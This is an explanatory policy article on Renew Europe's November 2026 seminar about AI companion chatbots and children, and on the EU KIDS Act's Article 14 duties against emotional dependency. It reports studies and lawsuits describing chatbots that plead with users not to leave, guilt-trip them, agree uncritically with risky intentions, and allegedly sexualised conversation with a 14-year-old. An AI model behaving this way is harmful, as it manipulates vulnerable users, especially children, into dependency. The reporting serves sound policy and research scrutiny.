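# Renew Europe on who is responsible when AI chatbots harm children (November 2026)

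## What Renew Europe said on 10 November 2026

Renew Europe is the liberal, centrist political group in the European Parliament. On 10 November 2026 it held a seminar there on children who turn to AI chatbots for companionship, and the same day it published a press release of fewer than 400 words. The release, *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), contains the beginnings of several answers, which concern quite different duties.

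Two kinds of product are at issue. An AI companion, such as Character.AI or Replika, is a chatbot designed for personal, emotionally engaging conversation. An all-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which the European Commission calls a "general conversational chatbot", has other uses, but a child can confide in it too. The provider is the company that develops a chatbot, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A minor is anyone under 18.

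In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the Parliament's research service, noted that the EU had no legal framework focused on AI companions. Three existing laws might still apply to them: the AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk; the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms; and the General Data Protection Regulation.

### Renew Europe and the making of EU law

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in groups organised by political affiliation rather than nationality. A group needs at least 23 MEPs from at least a quarter of the member states, and it receives staff, funds and speaking time. Renew Europe holds roughly a tenth of the 720 seats. Its MEPs come mostly from liberal and centrist national parties, among them Progresívne Slovensko in Slovakia, the Free Democrats in Germany and Renaissance, the party of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Groups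 try to vote as a bloc but cannot compel their members, so what two MEPs say at a seminar does not commit their colleagues to vote the same way or, strictly, bind their own votes.

In almost every field, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law, not a political group or the Parliament as a whole. The proposal then goes to the Parliament and to the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. Each can amend it, and it becomes law only when both approve the same wording.

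Committees do most of the Parliament's work. A committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur, who drafts its amendments and negotiates with MEPs from the other groups. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs at the November seminar, has been a rapporteur. According to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*, the Civil Liberties Committee appointed him for the AI section of a bill to simplify the EU's digital laws, and his counterparts included a German Christian Democrat, a Bulgarian Social Democrat and a Czech Green.

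### The EU KIDS Act

The law discussed at the seminar had been proposed less than two months earlier. The Parliament had already asked for something similar in a resolution on the protection of minors online, which MEPs adopted on 26 November 2025 by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions, according to Tamim (2025), in *Protection of Minors Online*. The resolution was not binding, since MEPs can use such texts only to press the Commission to act.

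Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, also convened a special panel on child safety online. It presented its final report on 13 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Special panel on child safety online report was released*. She previewed the EU KIDS Act in her State of the Union speech on 16 September, and the Commission formally published it the next day, according to LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*.

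Most of the news coverage was about the minimum age of 15 for children to open a social media account on their own. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, objects that this focus obscures most of the bill. He counts more than 40 articles, which also include a long list of duties on child-appropriate design and fairly concrete rules for establishing users' ages. Because the Commission chose a regulation, the rules would apply directly and uniformly in every member state, without national laws to implement them.

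Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the design duties cover AI companions and general conversational chatbots, as well as social networks, video-sharing services, online games and app stores. A provider must treat every user as a minor unless an age check has shown that the user is over 18. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would also supervise the chatbot rules. The account ages of 13 and 15 apply only to social media and video-sharing services, so a child's protection from a chatbot would depend mainly on how the provider had designed it.

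In early December 2026 the proposal was still at an early stage. The Commission had invited comments from children, parents, teachers and platforms until 26 November, and undertook to summarise them for the Parliament and the Council (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*). The Parliament had apparently not yet named a rapporteur. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, gave the bill a significant chance of passing because European governments broadly favour social media bans for young teenagers. That support is a reason to expect the age limits to survive, but it is weak evidence about the chatbot duties, which MEPs and ministers can still rewrite or delete.

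### The seminar and the press release

Renew Europe began its account with the two MEPs, who "examined how the proposed EU KIDS Act must protect children" seeking companionship from chatbots. It then paraphrased one duty in the proposal, which would require providers to keep children away from chatbot features that mimic personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Emotional dependency is a reliance on the chatbot for emotional support that is hard to give up and may displace human relationships. The group did not explicitly endorse the proposal or ask for any amendment, but the word "must" and the lack of any criticism imply that it supports the proposal.

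Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, of Progresívne Slovensko, argued that a child can know they are talking to a chatbot and still feel that they owe it time or affection. If she is right, a notice saying that the chatbot is a machine will not be enough. She imagined a child trying to leave and the chatbot answering "I'll be lonely without you". She said testing has to cover how a chatbot behaves "after weeks of conversation", by which point the child may trust it. She has also pressed the Commission on whether chatbot safeguards work across different languages, a practical concern because the EU has 24 official languages.

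McNamara, whom the group lists without a national party, said parents may be able to read a chatbot's messages to their child but will find it much harder to learn how the company had planned for it to respond to a lonely or distressed child. He wanted the people behind such design decisions to be able to explain how they tested for these dangers and what they did afterwards. He did not specify who should receive that explanation. It might be a parent, a supervising authority or a judge, and the company would have to reveal very different amounts to each. His view has some influence because he co-chairs the Parliament's working group on the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026), and the supervisors under that law would enforce the new chatbot rules.

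The keynote speaker was Megan Garcia, a US lawyer and child safety advocate who believes that chatbots on Character.AI contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, in 2024. Cifrová Ostrihoňová had raised his case in the Parliament a year before the seminar.

Only two sentences of the release concern the courts. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased compensation claims over AI, and promised to assess whether a new proposal was warranted. Renew Europe wrote that one question for that assessment is how easily families can seek redress (such as compensation or a court order) when a child suffers harm. The group did not ask for the directive back.

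The release ends by listing the other participants: the Commission, AI experts, and researchers from the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, who presented their study *An Analysis of AI Companions: Friendship without Boundaries*. The release gives the study's title but none of its findings. According to the headline, the seminar "exposes gaps in EU laws", but the text does not list any. The passage on redress comes closest to identifying one.

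### How far the statement speaks for the group

The release is weak evidence of what Renew Europe as a whole wants. It quotes two MEPs but contains no record of a group vote and no legal text. It also does not mention Macron, whose party belongs to the group, although the press had reported the day before that he had called for a ban on AI uses that endanger children. He may have been left out because of disagreement or just because the organisers had planned the seminar around something else, and the release does not show which.

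The group has issued fuller documents, but the main ones predate the EU KIDS Act. On 15 October 2025 it published a position paper on minors online, which Agence Europe's *Renew Europe group in European Parliament calls on European Commission* describes as having 15 points, aimed mainly at the addictive design of social networks. Its demands included child-safe default settings, age verification and firmer use of existing EU laws, including the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *Renew Europe urges European Commission to curb addictive design*. In the announcement by Renew Europe (2025), the MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin called for work on a European digital age limit.

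Six weeks later she welcomed the Parliament's resolution in similar terms, and Renew Europe (2025) called its adoption a turning point. The resolution went further on chatbots than anything in the November 2026 release. MEPs asked for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent, the same as for social media, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament adopted resolution on protection of minors online*. Renew Europe has therefore welcomed an age threshold for AI companions, as one item in a large non-binding package, but it did not repeat the demand at the seminar. The group does not seem to have published a comparable paper on the EU KIDS Act by early December 2026.

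### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a lonely 13-year-old has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a month. One night she types that she has to go to bed, and the chatbot generates a message pleading with her not to log off. Both MEPs and the Commission would hold the provider responsible. But a provider can be responsible in at least four ways, and a law that establishes one kind of responsibility may not establish the others.

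The provider might have had a duty to build a chatbot that does not beg. This duty, called safety by design, requires providers to build services that avoid foreseeable harms from the start. The provider breaches it by offering minors a chatbot that pleads with them, whether or not this particular girl is harmed, and a public authority enforces it. Renew Europe meant this kind of duty in its sentence on emotional dependency.

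Cifrová Ostrihoňová and McNamara asked for testing and explanation, which is a separate duty from avoiding designs likely to create dependency. Before launch, the provider could have simulated a month of conversation with a lonely child, counted how often the chatbot pleaded when the child tried to leave, changed that behaviour, and kept a record of the work. A company could do all this and still miss the fault, while one that tested nothing could release a safe chatbot by luck. The two duties support each other, since an authority that never sees test results will struggle to show that a design was likely to create dependency. Von der Leyen made a similar point in a statement that LaCasse quotes, saying that the Act is "reversing the burden of proof" so that platforms must show they are safe by design. However, they would have to show this to regulators, which does not by itself shift the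 burden of proof in a lawsuit.

If the girl stops sleeping, drops out of school and needs treatment, her parents may want to sue. A regulator's fine would not compensate them. The provider would have to be liable, meaning legally obliged to compensate someone for harm, and the parents would normally have to prove both the harm and its connection to the chatbot. On 10 November Renew Europe raised liability as a question for the Commission but did not offer an answer.

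The law might also have kept the chatbot away from her, through a ban, a minimum age or a requirement for official approval before any company offers such a product to children. The provider would then be at fault for letting her use the chatbot at all, however well it behaved, and the begging would hardly matter. Macron's call for a ban is an example of this approach. The press release does not call for any of these measures. Its sentence on emotional dependency would rule out certain features for children, but a provider that removed them could still offer the rest of the chatbot to 13-year-olds.

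## How a chatbot can harm a child

Renew Europe named one harm in its statement, emotional dependency, and its keynote speaker came to talk about another, the death of her son. Anyone who wants to hold a company responsible for either harm needs to explain how conversations with a chatbot could cause it, and to have some idea of how good the evidence is.

### What emotional dependency is

A child who cannot calm down without a chatbot, or who drops friends to make time for it, may be emotionally dependent on it. Dependency is easy to confuse with fondness or heavy use. A 13-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may just be fond of it, as children become fond of a toy, and lose interest when something better comes along. A boy who spends three hours a day on homework with ChatGPT is a heavy user, but he would probably not mind if his school moved him to another assistant.

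Harmful content is a separate problem from dependency. Negreiro and Anaç mention chatbots that have exposed children to sexualised conversations or prompted them to harm themselves. A single message of that kind can hurt a child who has just started using the app, and a filter can in principle catch it, whereas dependency can grow without any such message. The two problems can also make each other worse, since a child who has come to trust a chatbot will probably take a dangerous reply more seriously.

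Psychologists still disagree about how far the language of relationships and addiction applies to chatbot use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but thought the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They preferred to describe a wide spectrum of involvement. Doctors therefore have no agreed diagnosis for the 13-year-old, which is one reason lawyers can dispute where the legal threshold lies.

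Research on Replika helps show what is unusual about depending on a companion chatbot. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts a study in which Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts that Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. They found a pattern of "role-taking", in which users felt that Replika had needs and emotions of its own and that they had to attend to them. People rarely feel this way about cigarettes or video games. Cifrová Ostrihoňová described a very similar sense of obligation at the seminar. But people who post about Replika tend to have strong feelings about it, so the posts are evidence that the pattern exists, but not of how common it is.

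### How dependency can build up over weeks

The European consumer organisation BEUC worked with a law clinic at Sciences Po on a report about companion chatbots. In the report, BEUC says people use these chatbots as if in a relationship with them because the chatbots have memory, mirror users' emotions, are designed to seem human and are always available. The 13-year-old's month of conversations shows how these features could work together.

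A classmate might take weeks to tell a girl that he enjoys her company, while a companion app can generate the same words within minutes of her first using it. She knows the words come from software, but she still likes reading them and comes back the next day.

By then the app has stored what she told it, perhaps the name of her dog and a quarrel with her best friend. The software adds these details to the text the language model uses to produce its next reply, so the second conversation can open with a question about the quarrel. It looks to her as though someone has been thinking about her. Memory also makes the app harder to leave, because she would have to start from nothing with another app or a new friend. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of overreliance based on Reddit posts, found that teenage users reacted to what the system remembered and treated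 changes to the platform as changes to a relationship they valued.

Friends sleep, get bored and have other friends, but a chatbot is always available. Because it offers the quickest relief when a child is upset, she gets less practice at calling someone or waiting until the next day.

The replies are also agreeable. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. If she writes that nobody at school understands her, a good friend might tell her that she is being unfair, but the chatbot is more likely to reply with sympathy. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested this tendency by having nine simulated users talk to Character.AI in 25 scenarios, which produced 1,586 pairs of messages. The researchers judged 35.7% of the replies harmful. When a simulated user expressed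 a risky intention and the reply supported and mirrored it, the figure was 60.3%. Almost no replies set a boundary. The researchers concluded that harm often came from unqualified emotional agreement rather than hostility. Their earlier test of Replika, using the same procedure, gave similar results. However, simulated users cannot be hurt, and the rates depend on the scenarios chosen.

By the fourth week, the girl turns down a friend's invitation and tells the app, which replies that it loves having the evening with her. A moderator who read any one of the app's messages on its own would let it through. A test that checks one reply at a time will also miss the problem, which lies in the sequence of messages and in what she has stopped doing meanwhile. Most of what she has stopped doing would not appear in the company's records.

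This mechanism is plausible, and some evidence supports each part, but nobody has demonstrated the whole of it in children. Companion apps usually combine these features, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes.

### The Trinity College Dublin study

The findings that the researchers presented to MEPs at the seminar were very probably those in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). Their presentation was called *An Analysis of AI Companions: Friendship without Boundaries*, and the lab won a grant from the British government's AI Security Institute for a project whose title starts the same way (Trinity College Dublin, *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*). Maribeth Rauh leads that project (Irish Examiner, *Irish researchers to examine AI's risk to mental health*). She is also the first author of the paper, which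 the same institute funded.

The team listed more than 130 apps and chose the five companion apps with the most users: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. In November 2025 a researcher followed a fixed script in each app, opening an account, trying the free features, then buying a subscription and cancelling it. For the second and third rounds, two team members independently reviewed each app's recordings and marked what they saw.

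They recorded 276 dark patterns, which they defined as interface designs that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, intentionally or not. Many involved money. Paradot, for instance, told the user it was creating memories of her conversations, then showed her an advertisement for an upgrade when she clicked to see them.

The team's 171 examples of humanlike design have more to do with dependency. In 61, the app presented the character as having inner states, such as emotions or hunger. In another 46, the character could supposedly act in the physical world, for example by going out for coffee with the user. Replika displays a diary of what the character "did" while the user was away. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign the relationship a level, which the user raises by doing certain things in the app. Characters professed a connection with the user very soon after first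 contact. All five apps pushed users to return regularly, some with notifications and others with expressions of worry about their absence.

Rauh and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this method. Their walk-throughs were too short to reveal behaviour that emerges in long conversations, which is what Cifrová Ostrihoňová wants companies to test. They studied neither Character.AI nor ChatGPT, and no children took part. Some of the counts also depended on judgement, and the annotators disagreed about 11 of 89 cases in an open-ended category for unfamiliar dark patterns. The study is good evidence of what these companies had built by late 2025, but it was not designed to measure how the apps affect their users.

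### When the user says goodbye

Near the end of the script, the researcher told each character that she was about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi generated the reply "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's reply was "Why would you do that?", and Replika's was a question about what was making her want to stop. HiWaifu's character made her feel slightly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot produced only a picture of a character with a blank expression. Cifrová Ostrihoňová's invented line, "I'll be lonely without you", would not have been unusual among these replies. However, the Trinity team had only one message from each app, too few to show how often such replies occur.

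*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found manipulative tactics in roughly 40% of the apps' replies, including appeals to guilt and hints that the user was about to miss something. The researchers then reproduced the tactics in controlled conversations with about 3,300 American adults. Because they decided who received a manipulative reply, they could attribute the difference in behaviour to the message. The most effective tactics raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

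This is the firmest causal finding in the field, but it is narrow. It shows that a pleading or teasing message keeps adults in a conversation they had meant to end. The experiments did not include 13-year-olds, though it would be surprising if children that age were harder to manipulate than adults. Someone who stays ten minutes longer because a message irritated them has not become dependent. Such messages might contribute to dependency if repeated every night for a month, and Rauh and colleagues cite separate evidence that people feel more distress at separation from a chatbot tuned to seek a relationship.

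### What children report

The most detailed recent European figures come from France, where the polling company YouGov surveyed 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents from 24 to 30 June 2026 for interface, a European think tank on technology policy. Galissaire (2026) reports in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents of children that age put the figure at 26%. In the same age group, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most of these services set a minimum age of 13 in their terms.

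Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. If the sample was spread evenly across the ages, that is only about 30 children, so the figure could easily be off by several percentage points. In a larger Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The survey also found that 51% found it easy to talk to a chatbot about mental health and personal issues, compared with 37% for a psychologist, 61% for parents and 68% for friends.

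Among the 764 AI users in the French sample, 92% felt that at least one kind of AI tool took up more of their time than they would like. The survey covered four kinds, so a child who used them all had four chances to say yes. The figure was 59% among users of AI companions and 45% among users of general-purpose AI. EconoTimes' *French Parents Underestimate 11- and 12-Year-Olds’ Weekly Use of General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes Interface's warning that these answers were the children's own impressions and not a diagnosis of addiction.

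Half of the regular users of AI companions reported negative emotions at least weekly, against 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. The 38% includes the companion users, so the gap between them and the other teenagers must be somewhat wider than 12 points. But Galissaire points out that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion, and the survey cannot show which came first because it questioned each child only once. Something else, such as a bad year at school, could also cause both the low mood and the app use, in which case taking away the app would not cure the mood. The figures do show that unhappy teenagers are overrepresented among regular users of companion apps, so providers should design for them whatever the cause.

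### Evidence of benefit and of harm over time

Companions also comfort people. Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, summarises studies in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and notes that people with few friends may have no other support. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community of people with AI partners, found accounts of both therapeutic benefit and emotional dependency. A child with nobody to talk to at night might be better off with a good chatbot than with nothing, and a law that ignored this could also do some harm.

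The benefit may be short-lived. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues divided nearly 300 first-semester university students into groups. For two weeks, one group texted a fellow student they did not know, another chatted daily with an AI companion that the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, and a control group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person felt measurably less lonely afterwards, and the companion did no better than the journal. This result is hard to reconcile with the favourable studies unless the comfort of a conversation fades before it changes how lonely someone generally feels. The experiment is evidence against the companies' larger promises, but it did not find that the companion made students lonelier, and two weeks is a short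 time for dependence to develop.

Longer studies have produced more worrying results, but their designs are weaker. Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland examined people's use of AI companions over two years. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that relationships with a companion seemed to pass through the stages of a close human relationship, and emotional reliance gradually deepened. Users found comfort at first, but over time the habit could draw them away from people who mattered to them. Observing users for two years makes it easier to see what came first, but because they had chosen to use a companion, something else in their lives may have caused both the use and the distress.

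Yutong Zhang of Stanford University and colleagues published a study of AI companion users in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), the users who confided most had the lowest well-being, and the link was strongest in people with the fewest human contacts. Zhang compared AI companionship to junk food. That comparison holds only if confiding caused the harm, but people also have more to confide when their lives are going badly.

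*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-Being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions, such as text or voice, but let them choose how long to use it. Those who used it most also reported the most signs of dependence. The trial therefore supports conclusions about voice and text, but it does not show whether heavy use caused the dependence.

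### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, from Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, around the time he turned 14. He talked mainly to characters that other users had modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones*. Over the following months he withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. His parents noticed and sent him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but they did not know what he was doing on the app. He died by suicide in February 2024.

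That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders. She alleged that the company had released an experimental product to children without proper safeguards and had designed its characters to seem like real people. She said one character presented itself as her son's romantic partner, engaged him in sexual conversation and failed to direct him to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. She argued that he had become dependent on it and that this contributed to his death. She has since testified before the US Senate. Other families have brought similar suits. According to BEUC, their common allegations include sexual content, isolation from family and friends, and designs that create dependency.

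The company expressed its condolences and announced new safety measures, including messages that direct users to a suicide prevention line, but it did not accept blame. In court it argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, barred the case. American courts had rejected earlier attempts to hold the makers of films, music and games liable for a suicide, and the company asked for the same treatment. It argued mainly that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, whether or not a human had written them. Google said it had not built or managed the app.

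Judge Anne Conway ruled on these arguments in May 2025 and let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective design. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

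People often cite this ruling for more than it decided. On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway did not rule on whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell Setzer's death. She left the free speech question open, and her ruling does not bind other American judges.

This case will not provide a final answer, because Garcia and several other families agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms. A settlement is not an admission, and companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, which was a considerable concession about the product but not about this death. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy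 protection, which its chief executive blamed on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

Someone who says that a chatbot caused harm may mean that such products raise the risk for children in general, or that one product injured one child. A regulator writing design rules cares mostly about the overall risk, while a court hearing a family's case has to decide whether the product injured that child.

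The ideal evidence that companion chatbots cause dependency in a significant share of children would be an experiment that gave some children a companion with all its usual features and others a plainer version, then followed both groups for a year. An ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers give lonely 13-year-olds a product they suspect is dangerous. Researchers could more safely remove the pleading goodbyes or the long-term memory for a random half of existing users and check whether those users slept better or saw more of their friends. Providers could do this most easily, since they control the software and already hold the usage data. Until someone does, the evidence consists of a credible mechanism, a few experiments on adults and a number of correlations. That seems enough to justify precautions that take little away from children, such as removing guilt from goodbyes, but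 it is much too weak to support an estimate of how many children chatbots have seriously harmed.

Average effects would not settle a particular case. If companion chatbots doubled the risk of a rare outcome, many of the children who suffered it would have suffered it anyway, and an experiment could not identify them. A court has to read the child's conversations to see what the app generated and when, compare them with the child's sleep, schoolwork and medical notes, and ask whether the harm would probably have happened if the company had designed the app differently.

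Garcia had evidence of this kind in her son's conversations. But he had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, and the company's lawyers could have argued that he turned to the app because he was already unwell. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can worsen an illness it did not start. Garcia says the conversations contributed to his death, which is easier to prove than that they were the only cause. The parties settled, so no jury heard the experts on either side.

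## The duty to design against emotional dependency

Renew Europe's sentence on emotional dependency paraphrases one duty in Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission published as COM(2026) 681. The article would also limit what a chatbot can carry over from a child's earlier conversations. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they are small, monitor them afterwards.

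The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from "risky digital services and AI systems" and to uphold the single market. The second aim helps explain why the bill regulates design. According to Dreyer, national governments have traditionally controlled youth protection rules about content, so the Commission concentrated on how companies build their services and relied on the EU's power over the single market. Separating design from content works for a video platform, which can turn off autoplay without changing its videos. But a chatbot's design shows mostly in what it says, so an authority applying Article 14 will have to read conversations and judge their likely effect on a child.

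### Which chatbots Article 14 covers

The proposal takes most of its definitions from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, but adds new ones for AI companions and general conversational chatbots. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, finds the boundaries hard to predict but thinks the distinction matters little legally, because the same duties apply to both categories. A provider would therefore gain nothing by relabelling its companion as a general chatbot.

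The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds no meaningful policy distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, since the risks come from the language models and design features they share. A girl who confides in ChatGPT every night faces much the same risks as one who confides in Replika.

The outer boundary matters more, because a chatbot that fits neither definition falls outside Article 14. A shop's customer service bot presumably does, but a maths tutor that can also chat about the pupil's day is harder to place. New York's chatbot law, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, draws this line according to what the software can talk about. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a chatbot for customer service or technical assistance is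 exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. Under a test like that, a tutor that can discuss a pupil's loneliness would have to follow the rules.

Dreyer lists exemptions from the European bill, including non-profit encyclopaedias, educational and scientific services, open-source platforms and government services. A homework chatbot run by an education ministry might therefore escape duties that ChatGPT would have to meet. A provider could not avoid these duties by moving abroad, since the bill applies to services that users in the EU can reach.

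The duties cover chatbots that minors can access, so their effect depends heavily on how providers check age. A senior EU official told reporters that AI assistants and chatbots would have to use "age assurance", according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Age assurance is looser than exact verification and can include inferring someone's age from their behaviour or bank card details. Because users are presumed to be minors, an adult who declined the check would get the child's version of the chatbot. The lawyer Peter Caddock warned in Euronews' *The EU Kids Act* (2026) that the bill could impose new obligations on companies whose services are not aimed at children.

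### What providers would have to do

Article 14(1)(a) requires providers to avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh reads the article as not banning emotional engagement. A simulated relationship would breach it only if dependency was a likely result, and much of the dispute about Article 14 concerns that condition. Some public accounts make the rule sound broader than it is. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. *Europäische Union* (Margraf, Brandhorst et al., 2026), a collection of expert comments with a summary of the bill, describes a rule that chatbots must not feign emotions or consciousness.

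Under Article 14(1)(b), a chatbot could not by default use information from a minor's previous interactions in later conversations, except where safety requires it. The rule also covers analysis derived from those interactions, so a provider could not delete the transcripts but keep a profile recording that a girl is anxious and responds well to praise. The reasons given in Recital 32, part of the explanatory text before the articles, are that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

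The words "by default" do not settle who could switch the memory back on. According to Margraf and colleagues, the bill's protective settings stay on until the provider has established that the user is an adult. If that applies to memory, a 16-year-old could not enable it even with her parents' agreement. If minors or parents could enable it, companion apps would probably invite them to do so on the first screen, and the rule would achieve much less.

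A provider also needs to know where one conversation ends. ChatGPT users can open a new conversation for each topic, but a companion app may present a single thread that runs for months. The language model can read a long stretch of that thread each time it generates a reply. If the law treated the thread as one conversation, the app could use what a user confided weeks earlier without using any "previous" interaction. MEPs could prevent this by defining a conversation partly by time, so that a new one begins after a break of several hours, for instance.

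Providers would have to assess their system's risks before release and monitor it afterwards. Micro and small enterprises, which under the usual EU definition have fewer than 50 employees, would be exempt from the monitoring but not from the other duties. The exemption saves small firms some money, but it is poorly suited to this risk. A companion app with a small staff can reach a great many teenagers, and because dependency takes weeks to develop, a company is likely to discover it only after release.

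Social networks, video-sharing platforms and games also could not activate their built-in chatbots automatically, display them prominently or encourage minors to use them, and they would have to make opting out easy. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, wrote that the Act would "switch off AI chatbots for minors", which probably refers to this rule, though teenagers could still open a chatbot themselves.

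These limits address a common way for young children to encounter a chatbot. In the French survey that Galissaire describes, 23% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used generative AI embedded in social media, more than the share who used companions. Among embedded AI users of all ages surveyed, 57% said it took more of their time than they would like, almost as large a share as among companion users. As Dreyer points out, messaging services are not social networks under the bill, so the limits might not apply to an assistant inside a messaging app. The duties on dependency and memory would still apply if the assistant counted as a general conversational chatbot.

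Article 14 also requires parental tools to enable and control children's access, a matter that belongs with age limits rather than design.

### What EU law already required

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The ban might well cover a companion app that pressured a lonely child into spending hundreds of euros. But BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) found that it covers companion apps poorly, because the prohibited practices are hard to define with certainty and the test of "significant harm" often excludes psychological harm. Under Article 14, an authority would not have to show manipulation or significant harm, only that dependency was likely.

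The AI Act also requires providers to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which does little against dependency if Cifrová Ostrihoňová is right.

The Digital Services Act has a broader rule on children in Article 28, which requires online platforms that minors can access to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, again with an exemption for micro and small firms. Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the systemic risks they pose to minors. Galissaire cites a preliminary finding by the Commission that TikTok breached the Act through addictive design, with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications.

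However, this law was written for services that spread users' posts to the public, and a private exchange between a child and a chatbot is not obviously such a service. In *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) placed standalone chatbots in a "regulatory grey zone". Snapchat's My AI is part of a platform that the law plainly covers, but a companion app with its own website might not be covered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, recommended clarifying that the Digital Services Act applies to all chatbots and classing the large standalone ones as very large search engines (CCDH, 2026). It also proposed adding "online chatbots" as a separate category when the EU reviews the law in 2027.

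Classing chatbots as search engines would bring them under existing rules, which could be quicker than negotiating new ones. The largest providers would then have a general duty to manage risk, but there would be no specific rules on long-term memory or on chatbots that plead with users who say goodbye. Article 14 is more specific, and it also applies to small providers.

### Who would enforce it, and with what fines

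Under Article 34(2) of the KIDS Act, the authorities that enforce the AI Act would also enforce the duties on AI companions and general conversational chatbots. These are national market surveillance authorities and, in some cases, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so it would probably supervise ChatGPT. A small companion app running on another company's model would more likely answer to a national authority. Under Article 34(1), social networks, video-sharing services, gaming platforms and app stores would remain under the authorities responsible for the Digital Services Act.

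A single chatbot, such as Snapchat's My AI, could involve several authorities. If Snapchat displayed My AI too prominently to a 14-year-old, the Commission might handle it, since it already supervises Snapchat under the Digital Services Act. An AI Act authority would look at whether My AI's replies were likely to make her dependent, and a data protection authority would look at what it stored about her. Article 34(7) calls for these bodies to coordinate. Without good coordination, each could reasonably wait for another to act.

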